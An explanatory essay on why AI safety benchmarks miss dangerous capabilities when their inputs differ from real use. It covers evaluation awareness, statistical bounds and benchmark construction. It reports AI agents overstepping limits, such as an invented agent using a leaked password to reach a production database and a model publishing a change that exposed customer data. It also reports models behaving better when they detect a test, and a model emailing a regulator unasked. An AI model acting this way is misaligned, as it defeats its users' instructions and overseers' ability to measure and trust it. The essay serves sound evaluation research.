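# Dangerous AI capabilities that benchmarks can miss because their inputs differ from real use

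## How benchmark inputs differ from what deployed systems receive

An AI evaluation tests a model by scoring its responses to a set of inputs. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed inputs and a fixed scoring rule, so that many models can take the same test. AI developers run benchmarks before releasing a model, partly to learn whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, and how often it deceives users or complies with requests it should refuse. After release, the model works inside a product, where nobody has prepared its inputs. Users might paste in half a log file, leave out important details, or return to the same conversation the next morning.

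A *raw deployment input* is what a deployed system receives, including earlier turns, files, tool results and errors, before anyone selects or edits it. A *curated input* is a test input that someone wrote, generated, or selected because it is hard, clear or likely to cause a failure. An *adapted input* is a real input or other existing material that an evaluator has changed to fit the test, for example by shortening, cleaning or translating it, or by converting text to speech. *Coverage* is the extent to which a test set contains the kinds of input found in deployment.

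Benchmark inputs can differ from real ones in context as well as wording. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) distinguishes the content of an input from the task and the context of the interaction. In its audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the systems' accuracy and even their ranking could differ between the API and the public chatbot when the content was the same.

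### What a model can do, and how often it does it

A *capability* is what a model can do under some input and setup, whether or not it usually does so. A *behaviour rate* is how often a model does a given thing on a stated set of inputs, and *prevalence* is the behaviour rate on deployment traffic. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. A model that can write working malware but refuses 999 in 1,000 requests for it has the capability, and its behaviour rate on those requests is 0.1%. The same model may have a quite different rate on other requests.

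As Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a harm rate therefore depends not only on the model but also on how testers try to elicit the harm, how they score outputs, which threat they consider and how they sample inputs. Kaur adds that one reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that the model is capable of the harm. But when the harm is rare, Kaur notes, a test that finds no harmful outputs is very weak evidence that the model is incapable of it, because a capable model would most likely have produced the same result.

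A benchmark can miss a capability because none of its inputs elicit it. The rates it measures can also be inaccurate if its inputs are unrepresentative. Evidence of one of these failures is often not evidence of the other.

### From a user's message to a test item

In an invented example, a developer has spent the afternoon working on a billing service with a coding agent, a model that can read files, run commands and edit code. Early on, she told it to leave the production database alone. She has since attached a server log of several thousand lines, one of which contains a database password. The agent's last command, an update to the test database, failed with a permission error. Now she writes, "still broken?? just get it working before the demo, keep it short." The danger is that the agent could find the password in the log and use it to get past the error by accessing the production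 database, despite her earlier instruction.

An evaluator turning this into a test item would probably start by deleting the log file, because it contains customers' names, or replacing it with a short, clean one. Either change also removes the password. Even evaluations designed to be realistic can leave out attachments. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested deployment simulation, which replays the opening part of real conversations and has an unreleased model write the next response. Its main ChatGPT sample excluded conversations with file attachments because the processing pipeline could not yet handle them.

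Next the evaluator shortens the *prefix*, the part of a conversation up to and including the user message to which the model must respond. This removes the instruction about the production database, so the evaluator can't see whether the agent would forget it. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measures how much history real coding work carries, using logs of about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the agents Claude Code and Codex. At the median step, the model received about 119,000 tokens (word fragments) of accumulated history and 875 new ones. About nine steps in ten followed a tool result rather than a user message, so much of that history is presumably file contents and command output. Half of the sessions contained no more than one user request, so long human conversations are a minority even here. A benchmark task, by contrast, replays one request in isolation,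 so this history never builds up.

The request itself also differs. An evaluator can't score a request like "just get it working", so they specify that the update script must run on the test database and pass certain tests. The agent then no longer has to decide how far to go. According to *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), prominent benchmarks tend to read like standardised exams or technical documentation. Real developers are less orderly. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers, who corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. These programmers had opted in to public logging and are early adopters, so the exact figures may not apply to other users.

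Harmless instructions such as "keep it short", which a benchmark would leave out as irrelevant, may affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tested OLMo 2, an openly released model, on 120 real user prompts that joined a harmful request to a harmless instruction such as a word limit, sampling 100 responses to each. The model complied about 7% of the time with the instruction attached, and almost never without it. Xiao and Aranguri argue that standard safety tests miss this because they present the harmful request alone. The study measured how often the model complied, and nothing in the result suggests that a word limit gave it an ability it had lacked.

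The evaluator also leaves out the failed command, either by starting the agent in a fresh environment where everything works or by removing the tools and asking in plain text what an agent should do about a permission error. But the failed command was the agent's reason to look for another way to get access, and Williams and colleagues remark, without giving a figure, that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment.

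Testing a model without the tools it has in deployment can also miss dangerous behavior. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven tasks in which an innocent instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene, such as a knife whose only free resting place is a child's toy box. The information revealing the hazard was available in every version, but the interface ranged from a chat question to control of a simulated robot arm. Unsafe actions rose from 14% of episodes in chat to 47% on the arm. The whole increase came from the three models with openly downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable change. The robot tasks are also curated inputs in a simulator, so the 47% does not estimate how often models act unsafely in real use. The results do show that, for some models, a chat test can be a poor guide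 to behavior with tools.

Last, the evaluator adds a rule that counts the item as solved if the tests pass. The tests would also pass if the agent had used the password to make the script run. This leaves a two-line instruction, a clean repository and a set of tests, which together are a reasonable way to find out whether a model can repair a script.

### Five ways to get a false negative

A *false negative* is a harmful case that a test or detector passes as harmless. A *detector* is a classifier or monitor that flags harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Its *recall* is the share of harmful cases it flags. A *grader* is a model or person that labels responses in a study. The billing example illustrates five ways a false negative can arise.

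1. The input type is absent. If no test item contains a long log with a password in it, the agent never gets the chance to misuse one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, describe such a gap: many cyber benchmarks concentrated on autonomous hacking and did not effectively cover the plain technical questions that attackers put to a chat assistant.

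2. Adaptation removes the cue that matters. The item descends from a real conversation, but the evaluator has cut the password, the error or the request for brevity. The cue may look so trivial that nobody thinks of keeping it.

3. The test is too short or lacks tools. An agent that would try the password after its fourth failed command looks harmless in a test that stops after one. A model without a terminal can only describe what it would do.

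4. The model recognises the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that an input is a test, and a model that has it may behave better than it would with a real developer. A spotless repository and an exam-style instruction are the sort of thing that can give a test away.

5. The grader or detector does not recognise the harm. The agent uses the password, the tests pass, and the grader records a success. A detector that looks for openly malicious requests would find none in this conversation.

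The effect of evaluation awareness is the hardest of these to judge. Models can tell tests from real use when asked. In OpenAI experiments by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. It is less clear whether this ability changes how models behave. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour and inserting thoughts of being tested reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on the answers.

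Models behave differently in more realistic tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) revised simulated audits until models found them harder to tell from real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then went along more often with harm embedded in routine work. GPT-5.5 scored as less concerning, largely because the realistic scenarios no longer contained the triggers for its drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator unasked. The revised audits were also longer and less blunt, so the changes in behaviour cannot be attributed solely to models being less able to recognise a test.

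### Why evaluators curate at all

Benchmark designers tidy test inputs partly to make tests repeatable. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how, in deployment, the model and the user generate the prompts together, since each reply shapes what the user asks next. Two models tested on live traffic therefore soon receive different inputs, which makes a difference in their scores hard to interpret.

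Privacy can also keep real inputs out of benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues released their trace of coding sessions without the text of user messages, tool calls or tool results, keeping only character counts. Outside researchers can learn how long the real inputs were but cannot reconstruct them.

Evaluators also need clear labels, and curating a benchmark to get them can reveal a capability instead of hiding it. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 programmers screened 1,699 of its items. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the cleaned version. Easier items may explain part of the increase, but OpenAI also found gains among items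 of similar difficulty. The vague descriptions and faulty tests had made the model look weaker than it was. OpenAI later stopped using the cleaned version too, for reasons it gives in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

For rare but severe risks, evaluators have to write the test inputs themselves, because they cannot wait for a customer to attempt a biological weapon. The setting cannot be fully real either. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or military systems, and should not try to.

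For such risks, the evaluator wants to know the most that a model can do, since a determined attacker will not stop at the first refusal or bug. This requires *elicitation*, a deliberate effort to make a model show a capability it has. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold (the software that feeds a model its task and tools) and 28.3% with a better one. A sample of traffic involves no comparable effort, because it shows what users happened to ask for, with whatever skill and patience they had. A million conversations about spreadsheets and homework would provide very little evidence about whether the model could hack into a bank.

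Auditors may also have to choose between using computing power to make audits more realistic and using it to find more concerning behaviour. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used extra computing power to run longer audits with many branches, the worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than their realistic audits did, but was less realistic.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Benchmarks may misjudge how often dangerous capabilities and behaviours appear because their inputs differ from those in real use. A stronger concern is that some capabilities appear only on raw inputs, so no benchmark of curated or adapted inputs would reveal them.

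The weak form is fairly easy to test. A researcher runs the same model on test inputs and deployment inputs, applies the same grader to both, and compares the rates. The OLMo 2 and robot experiments come close to this, although both compare one kind of test input with another. The strong form requires much more evidence. A researcher has to show that a model exhibits a behavior on a raw input and that serious elicitation on curated inputs failed to produce it. A clean benchmark score does not establish that elicitation failed, since the benchmark may not have tested for the behavior.

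The strong claim, that some capabilities appear only on raw inputs, faces a further difficulty. An evaluator who has seen a capability on a raw input would naturally copy that input, remove the names and add it to the benchmark. If the model still shows the capability, then the capability is not limited to raw inputs, and the benchmark had missed it only because it lacked a suitable test case. This is a weaker claim, though it would hardly reassure a developer who learned of the capability after release.

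## Surveys of how safety benchmarks are built

Whether a benchmark can miss a dangerous behaviour depends first on what its inputs contain, and several research groups have surveyed published benchmarks to check this. These surveys can show that a kind of input is missing, but not that the gap hid a dangerous capability or a high rate of dangerous behaviour. That would require running models on the missing inputs, and surveying benchmarks mostly involves reading papers.

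### Forty benchmarks for agents

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks from 2023 to early 2026 that test whether a model behaves safely when it can take actions. They excluded text-only tests, such as toxicity benchmarks. They also excluded tests of how well agents complete tasks, such as SWE-bench, so their findings mostly concern behaviour, not capability.

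Li, Fung and colleagues coded each benchmark on six points: where the pressure to misbehave comes from, how closely the environment resembles a real one, what the agent can do, how scoring works, how finely the agent's conduct is graded, and whether usefulness counts alongside safety. Most of the benchmarks run agents with constrained abilities in sandboxes (isolated test environments), and often score safety alone. They conclude that the realism of the environment systematically affects how safe a model appears. This is plausible, but the benchmarks they compared also differ in their tasks and scoring. The robot experiment in *SayDo* is better evidence for the same conclusion because it changed the interface but kept the tasks the same.

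They also found that benchmarks concentrate on risks imposed on the agent from outside, such as a harmful request or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and neglect risks that come from the agent itself. The billing example is of the second kind, since it involves a tired developer and a stray password but no attacker.

Long sessions can also be dangerous without an attacker. When the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) fills up, the software around the agent summarises the earlier conversation, and the summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li, Fung and colleagues cite a real incident of this kind, along with work by Hadeliya and colleagues in which refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. The median step in the TraceLab coding sessions was longer than that, so a benchmark of short tasks would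 leave out a condition that is common in coding work.

ToolEmu, one of the catalogued benchmarks, tests for mistakes in tool use. Its developers checked the failures they identified and validated 68.8% of them as real-world risks. This check measures false alarms but doesn't measure how many real failures the test would have missed.

Li, Fung and colleagues also tested whether four of the benchmarks ranked twelve models similarly. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), no more than expected by chance. A developer could therefore look good or bad depending on the benchmark. However, the four benchmarks cover different risks (harmful requests, injected instructions and misaligned goals), and a model may well handle one better than another. The low agreement is a reason to distrust any single "safety" ranking,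 but it doesn't show which benchmark, if any, resembles deployment.

### Known risks and preset prompts

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed a larger and more mixed set of 210 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by whether evaluators are aware of the risk and how well they understand it. In 170 of the 210, the developers had chosen in advance both the type of risk and the prompts that should trigger it, for example by inserting demographic groups into a template or reusing a list of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Another 33 were designed to find new variants of risks already understood, for example by automatically mutating prompts. Five covered problems that machine-learning researchers had documented but safety evaluators tend to ignore, such as how models cope with data unlike their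 training data, and two uncovered risks that nobody had anticipated.

The figure of 170 suggests that most benchmarks can only find what their developers already had in mind. It is not a count of benchmarks with artificial inputs, because a benchmark made of real users' messages would also be included if its developers had picked the messages to illustrate a known risk. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks documented their own blind spots, so readers often get no warning of this limitation.

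Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, one of which is that developers tie benchmark measurements to deployment. They argue that a benchmark score usually stands in for something else. A refusal rate, for example, stands in for the harm that users would suffer, and halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm. Of the benchmarks, 166 reported only or mainly a share of passes and failures, and just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

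They illustrate the gap between a score and real exposure with a short calculation. They take the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused benchmark prompts in a given category of harm. They then multiply the share it did not refuse by the share of real requests that fall into that category, which they estimate from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

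| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of WildChat requests | Unrefused requests per million, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. The paper gives about 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures do not follow from its own inputs and put the two categories in the wrong order. The general point still holds with the arithmetic corrected. The refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, while the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800.

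The calculation corrects for how often a category comes up in real use, but it assumes that the model refuses real requests in that category as often as it refuses benchmark prompts. Xiao and Aranguri's finding about harmless word limits shows how that assumption could fail. An evaluator would have to run the model on the real requests to check it.

Both reviews deal mainly with how models behave. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looks at capability, but only at the biological-risk tests that developers described in their model cards, the documents they publish with a model. Closed-ended questions with automatic grading made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such questions are about as far from raw deployment inputs as a test can get. This matters less for measuring capability than for measuring how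 often a model behaves a certain way, because a clear question is a good way to elicit what a model knows. But a model may do better or worse with a photograph of a failed experiment and half a page of notes than it does on these questions, and the count can't show how large the difference is.

### Why developers seldom go back to real use

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026, then coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Four of the developers worked in industry and one in academia. They had worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, but none represented cyber or biological testing.

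The industry participants said they did not use published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems. They relied on internal evaluations that drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and one participant described these evaluations as constantly adapting. By contrast, four of the five participants had not updated their benchmarks since publishing them and had no plans to.

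The participants who did not regularly update their benchmarks gave largely practical reasons. One had meant to maintain his but had little incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data, which was hard to get in his field, mental health. The participant who did update regularly was worried about leakage, where developers may train on prompts that have been made public, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. Leakage adds to the difficulty of using real conversations, which are already hard to obtain and clear for publication and, in this participant's view, start to lose their value once published.

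The tension between rigour and realism was clearest in labelling. The participant who worked on mental health said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. He used training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring his annotators closer to agreement. He and another participant saw disagreement as an obstacle to a valid test. A third thought that people really do differ about safety and that a benchmark should cover the range of their views.

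Li, Tang and colleagues note that developers disclosed uncertainty about the labels in 94% of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues, and often responded by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline items. This is a sensible way to get reliable scores, but it also removes the cases where a careful person would have to stop and think, which may be where a model is most likely to go wrong.

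We can't tell from five interviews how common any of these practices are, and the participants were recruited mainly through the researchers' own networks and social media. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have wanted to appear competent. Still, people who build benchmarks for a living described relying on something else. Their internal evaluations may cover raw inputs much better than the published ones do, but outsiders mostly can't check because companies rarely share them.

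### Anthropic's case for testing whole conversations

Anthropic published recommendations on 13 November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company argued that comparisons of how safe models are can only be as sound as the evaluations behind them, and that details as small as the order of the answer options can change the results. It wanted safety evaluations to measure whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, not only what the model can do.

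Much of the argument concerns single-prompt tests. People often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. The newspaper Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless alone. Anthropic therefore recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model, and failing the tested model if any of its responses in the conversation is inappropriate.

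If one bad response fails a whole conversation, a model with an independent 2% chance of a bad response at each turn would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations, so failure rates per conversation can't be compared directly with failure rates per response.

Simulated users provide the history that single prompts lack, and they let the conversation take directions its designer did not script. Their inputs are still curated, however, since an evaluator sets the user's harmful goal, and the simulated user writes like a model. In separate guidance on designing evaluations, Anthropic calls for scenarios that are a credible proxy for real use, with variations in tone and situation, and for a test environment that matches the risk being tested.

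Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access after incidents in its own testing. This was presumably the right decision, but an agent tested offline isn't exposed to the open web, as it would be in deployment.

### From bug report to test task

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding-agent benchmark was built, in enough detail to follow how real material enters it and what happens to that material afterwards. Each of the benchmark's 212 tasks has a built-in hazard and a "capability twin", which is the same kind of work without the hazard. If an agent fails the twin, avoiding harm on the original task doesn't count in its favour, because it may have been unable to do the work.

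Feng and colleagues decided which risks to cover by reading problems that users of Codex and Claude Code had reported on GitHub, along with the safety policy for Claude Code's automatic mode. They derived nine classes of harm from these sources, including leaking sensitive data, destroying protected files and misreporting results. For individual scenarios, they also drew on public catalogues of software vulnerabilities and weaknesses. These sources supply the kinds of failure and their mechanisms, but the agent under test never receives the original sessions behind the user reports.

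A language model then writes the scenarios, ten at a time, using a design guide and some examples written by people. Each scenario specifies the engineering task, the trap, a cue that should alert a careful agent, a harmful path and a safe one. Some are based on a documented issue or vulnerability, and others are invented and labelled as such. A model scores each scenario out of 30 for realism and five other qualities. Scenarios scoring 24 or more are accepted, those scoring 18 to 23 go to a human reviewer, and the rest are discarded. A model therefore makes the first judgement of whether a software engineer might plausibly meet the situation, though human reviewers can overrule it.

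A coding agent next turns each scenario into a working environment, with a code repository, any local services it needs, and a program that checks for the harm. For safety, the passwords are fake and stolen data goes to a local receiver. These substitutions probably reduce realism only slightly if the agent doesn't notice them. Realism is reduced more by the rule that each environment keeps only the components that the task and its safety decision require, so that human reviewers can follow it. Feng and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for their minimal working directories, and by their own count their tasks are much longer, averaging 14.7 turns against 3.5 to 7 in the benchmarks they compare. But their totals of roughly nine billion tokens and 890,000 model calls average about 10,000 tokens per call, while the median step in TraceLab involved about twelve times as many. A mean and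 a median are not strictly comparable, and the two groups may count tokens differently, but the gap is large.

Before accepting a task, the developers test it on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The model should cause the harm in the risky version and complete the harmless version. If it doesn't, the developers need a documented reason to keep the task. This checks that the trap works, but it also favours harms that a weak model can cause over those that require more skill, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

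Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caused verified harm on 20.9% of the tasks whose twins it could reliably complete. A task counts as harmful if any of four attempts causes harm, so the rate per attempt is between 5.2% and 20.9%. Neither number estimates how often the agent causes harm in real use, because every task puts a hazard in its path and most real coding requests presumably contain none. The checking programs also test only for the harm that each scenario specifies, so an agent that avoided the trap but did other damage could pass.

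Where the hazard appears may also matter. Ten of the eleven models did worse when it was in files, search results or command output than when it was in the user's request. The two groups contain different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

Feng and colleagues ran the same tasks under five scaffolds. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of eligible tasks with Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal research scaffold, and on 77.0% with Codex, although it completed the same share of the tasks' harmless counterparts with both. For each of the other eight models tested with both scaffolds, the harm rate changed by no more than about five percentage points.

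The scaffolds differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. One possible cause is the text that Codex adds to the model's input, which includes an instruction to keep going until the request is completely resolved. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data to anyone with a link. It considered pausing, reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled that out, and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. Deployed agents receive those instructions as part of their input. A developer who tested GLM-5.3 only with the simpler scaffold would have seen little more than a third of the harm.

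## What a test set of a given size can rule out

Adding more tasks of the same kinds to a benchmark such as V³AST-Bench, which has 212, can help reveal misbehaviour that is rare on the types of input it already includes. However many are added, they won't reveal misbehaviour that occurs only on types of input the benchmark lacks.

### Two averages of the same model

For any input x, let r(x) be the probability that the model shows a given behaviour when it receives x. Prevalence is the average of r(x) over deployment inputs. The rate that a benchmark measures is, apart from chance, the average of r(x) over test inputs. Both can be split by type of input:

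prevalence = sum over types of (share of deployment inputs) × (rate on that type)

benchmark rate = sum over types of (share of test inputs) × (rate on that type)

If the test items of each type resemble the deployment inputs of that type, each type has the same rate in both lines and only the shares differ.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 turns with an attached file and never on other turns, and that 2% of turns have a file. Then

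prevalence = 0.02 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.00002,

or 2 in 100,000 turns. A product that handles ten million turns a day would produce about 200 cases a day. In a benchmark without files, the share of the risky type is zero, so

benchmark rate = 0 × 0.001 + 1 × 0 = 0.

The number of items appears nowhere in this calculation. The score is zero with a hundred items and with a hundred million.

Here, "type" means whatever feature of the input the behaviour depends on, and the evaluator may not know what that feature is. If the model misbehaves only on long, messy files, a benchmark of only short, clean files contains no inputs of the relevant type.

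How common an input is in real traffic matters less for capabilities, since one input that elicits a capability is enough to show that the model has it.

### What a run of zeros rules out

Now suppose that the test inputs are a random sample of deployment inputs and that the model never shows the behaviour. If the true rate is p, one input produces no case with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs produce none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, an evaluator rules out a rate at 95% confidence if it would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is therefore the one for which

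(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the file example, for samples of real traffic in which 2% of turns have files.

| Turns sampled | 95% upper bound if no case appears | Cases expected at the true rate | Chance of seeing none |
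|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 150,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 20 | almost zero |

Even 100,000 real turns would miss the behaviour about one time in seven.

A test set must be larger to give the same assurance if the system fails a few cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives sample sizes for showing with 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time. This takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

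Kaur calculates how many trials without harm a given tolerance for risk requires. A regulator might consider an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and start from even odds that the model is unsafe. That regulator would need 915 trials without harm if an unsafe model does harm 1 time in 100, 9,204 if it does so 1 time in 1,000, and 92,097 if it does so 1 time in 10,000. Kaur considers 915 trials comfortably within existing practice and 92,097 beyond it. These figures are for distinguishing the unsafe model from one that does harm half as often. Distinguishing it from a model that never does harm would take about half as many trials.

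All of these calculations require independent trials. A benchmark of 1,000 items might consist of 50 templates with 20 names inserted into each. If the name makes no difference to the model, the benchmark contains only about 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 6% rather than 0.3%.

The zero results that developers publish can be hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from AI developers. The OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of challenges, with 30 attempts at each. In the Gemini report, each challenge got between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on its complexity. None of these counts can be used as n. A 0% reported without a denominator may not even mean zero cases, since it could be a small number rounded down.

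The bound also applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled. Suppose 100,000 randomly chosen turns without files are clean. The rate on such turns is then below about 3 in 100,000, but the rate on turns with files could be anything up to 100%. The most the evaluator can conclude about prevalence is

0.98 × 0.00003 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.02.

This upper bound of 2% is a thousand times the true rate in the example, and another billion items without files would hardly lower it. If 3,000 turns with files were also clean, the bound on prevalence would fall to about 5 in 100,000, with slightly lower confidence because the new figure combines two bounds.

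### Sampling more heavily where the risk is

An evaluator can learn more about how common a behaviour is from a deliberately unrepresentative sample than from a representative one, provided they know how it is unrepresentative. If a behaviour occurs on 1 in 10 million turns, a random sample of a million turns contains 0.1 cases on average, so about nine in ten such samples contain none.

Suppose the evaluator knows that the behaviour occurs only when an agent has both a production password and a failing command. These turns make up 1 in 1,000 of the total, and the model misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 of them. If the evaluator draws 100,000 turns from this group alone, they should see about ten cases. The rate in the sample is far higher than in deployment, but multiplying it by the group's share of traffic corrects for that:

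(10 / 100,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 in 10 million.

This is *stratified sampling*, in which the evaluator divides the inputs into groups, samples some more heavily than others, and weights each group's rate by its true share. A uniform sample would need 100 million turns to produce ten cases, which is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. The evaluator still has to search roughly 100 million turns to find 100,000 that contain a password and an error message, but checking a turn for these takes much less work than running a model on it and grading the response.

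*Importance sampling* extends the idea to individual inputs. If an input x has probability p(x) in deployment and the evaluator draws it with probability q(x), each harmful case is weighted by p(x)/q(x), so an input drawn a thousand times more often than it occurs in deployment counts for a thousandth of a case. The estimate is correct on average for any q that is above zero wherever harm can occur. If q is zero for some harmful inputs, the coverage problem returns, because weighting can't account for inputs that are never drawn.

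Many safety benchmarks, V³AST-Bench among them, are heavily selected samples for which nobody knows the weights.

Stratification fails if the evaluator picks the wrong group. Suppose the agent misbehaves because an automatic summary has dropped an instruction, regardless of whether the turn contains a password. The 100,000 turns with passwords would then almost certainly contain no cases, and the rule of three would correctly limit that group's contribution to prevalence to 3 in 100 million. But only the evaluator's general sample, if there was one, would cover the other 99.9% of turns. If that sample had a million turns and no cases, the upper bound for the rest of traffic would be 3 in a million, 30 times the true rate.

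A group that contains only some of the harmful cases may be more misleading than one that contains none. If a group contains 40% of them, the evaluator will find some, reweight them and report a prevalence 60% too low, with no sign of the error in the data. The same happens if the evaluator uses a detector to find the risky turns and it misses some.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing for failures that nobody has thought of. The evaluator draws inputs at random and keeps updating an upper bound on the probability that the next one will reveal a failure not yet seen. Testing can stop once this bound falls below a chosen threshold. The bound has to depend on the results so far. Without assumptions about the inputs, a bound fixed in advance could only be 100%, because there might always be many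 failures that are each too rare to have appeared.

The bound is useful because the evaluator doesn't have to guess which inputs are risky. But they have to sample inputs independently from the right distribution, and the bound doesn't cover failures on inputs outside it. Even with the right distribution, they can only find behaviours common enough to appear in a sample of traffic. Williams and colleagues preregistered a detection threshold for their deployment simulation.

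### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a small sample

Some behaviours are too rare to measure by counting them in a sample of practical size. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events never seen in development are likely to become prominent at the scale of deployment, and says the study of such events is still at an early stage. Methods so far replace the count of harmful responses with a more informative measurement.

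Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each query comes to producing harm. They call the probability that a response to a query shows the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Two queries may both get a refusal on the first try, although one would produce harmful instructions once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. Their forecast has four steps:

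1. Draw a sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.

2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.

3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.

4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

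In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce harm about 4 times in 10,000 attempts, even though the evaluator never saw a query nearly that bad.

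The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, whose tail gives this straight line. They also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

To test the method on misuse, researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

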